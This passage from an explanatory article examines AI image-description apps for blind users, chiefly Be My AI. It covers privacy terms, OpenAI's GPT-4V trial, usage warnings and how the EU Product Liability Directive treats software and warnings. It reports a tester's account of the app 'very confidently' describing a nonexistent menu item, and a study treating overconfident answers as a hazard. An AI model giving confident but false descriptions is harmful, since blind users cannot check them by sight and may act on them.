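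The biggest drawback of handing over to a person may be the loss of privacy. Be My Eyes records and stores video calls, photographs and questions to its AI. Its terms also give it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and commercialise users' recordings, including their name, voice and likeness. The company advises people not to share health information or addresses, but many prescription labels show both. Aira's interpreters do sign a confidentiality agreement. Many of the people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed preferred AI when privacy mattered most, which makes sense if the alternative is showing their medicines to a stranger. But Be My AI also sends photographs to another company for processing.

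An assistant that hands over should therefore ask before it connects the call, and say who will see the picture.

### Warnings and everyday use

Warnings about these risks date from the product's beginning. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), a safety document for the company's first widely available model that could process images, covers the trial of Be My AI. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the app from March to early August 2023, and by September 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI.

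One Be My Eyes tester said the app had "very confidently" described a menu item that didn't exist. OpenAI reported that such errors became rarer and less severe during the trial, and that Be My Eyes still warned users not to rely on the app for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street. Users could also switch from the AI to a person.

The warnings are much the same three years later, although many better models have come out. Be My Eyes added new restrictions on AI in February 2026 and put its safety advice near the top of the terms in plain language. It also marks emphasised passages with asterisks so that screen reader users don't miss them.

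The company's promotion sounds different from its terms. Its app-store page offers AI help "in a wide variety of situations", with make-up and translation as examples. In an undated interview with Hadley, Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes listed "any and all sorts of navigation" among the things people had used the service for, and said its only real limits were imagination and human kindness. "Navigation" can mean finding a room as well as crossing a road, so this doesn't flatly contradict the terms, but a listener could easily conclude that the app is a mobility aid.

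People use the products in ways the terms rule out. Many of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed would rely on AI for medicine labels, and the blind people in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study used Be My AI to locate things. Some presumably hadn't read the warnings, and others may have had no better option at the time.

The terms also make users responsible for evaluating the accuracy of what the AI tells them, which makes little sense for someone who opened the app because she can't see the label. *Sighted by Default* (2025), a study of live AI assistance, treats overconfident answers as a safety hazard because they are given as if the user could check them by sight. A warning about the particular picture, such as "the last digit of the dose is blurred", would help her far more than a general one she agreed to months ago.

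### What EU law says about software and warnings

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers compensation for harm such as injury or property damage, so it does not apply to an answer that only wastes someone's time.

Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud. The directive covers an app that a company supplies in the course of its business, even if the app is free.

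A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To judge this, a court has to consider the product's labelling and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the specific needs of its intended users. For an app that describes pictures to blind people, the court would have to consider that many users can't check the descriptions by sight.

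Warnings are part of the assessment, but according to the directive's preamble they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble also counts misuse as foreseeable use if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Under the directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. This matters for Be My Eyes, whose terms ask users to waive all legal claims over harm from the AI's output, in every jurisdiction.

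None of this settles whether a particular assistant is defective. The preamble also distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, such as the content of media files and e-books, which is not. It doesn't specify whether a wrong dose that an app reads aloud counts as software or information.
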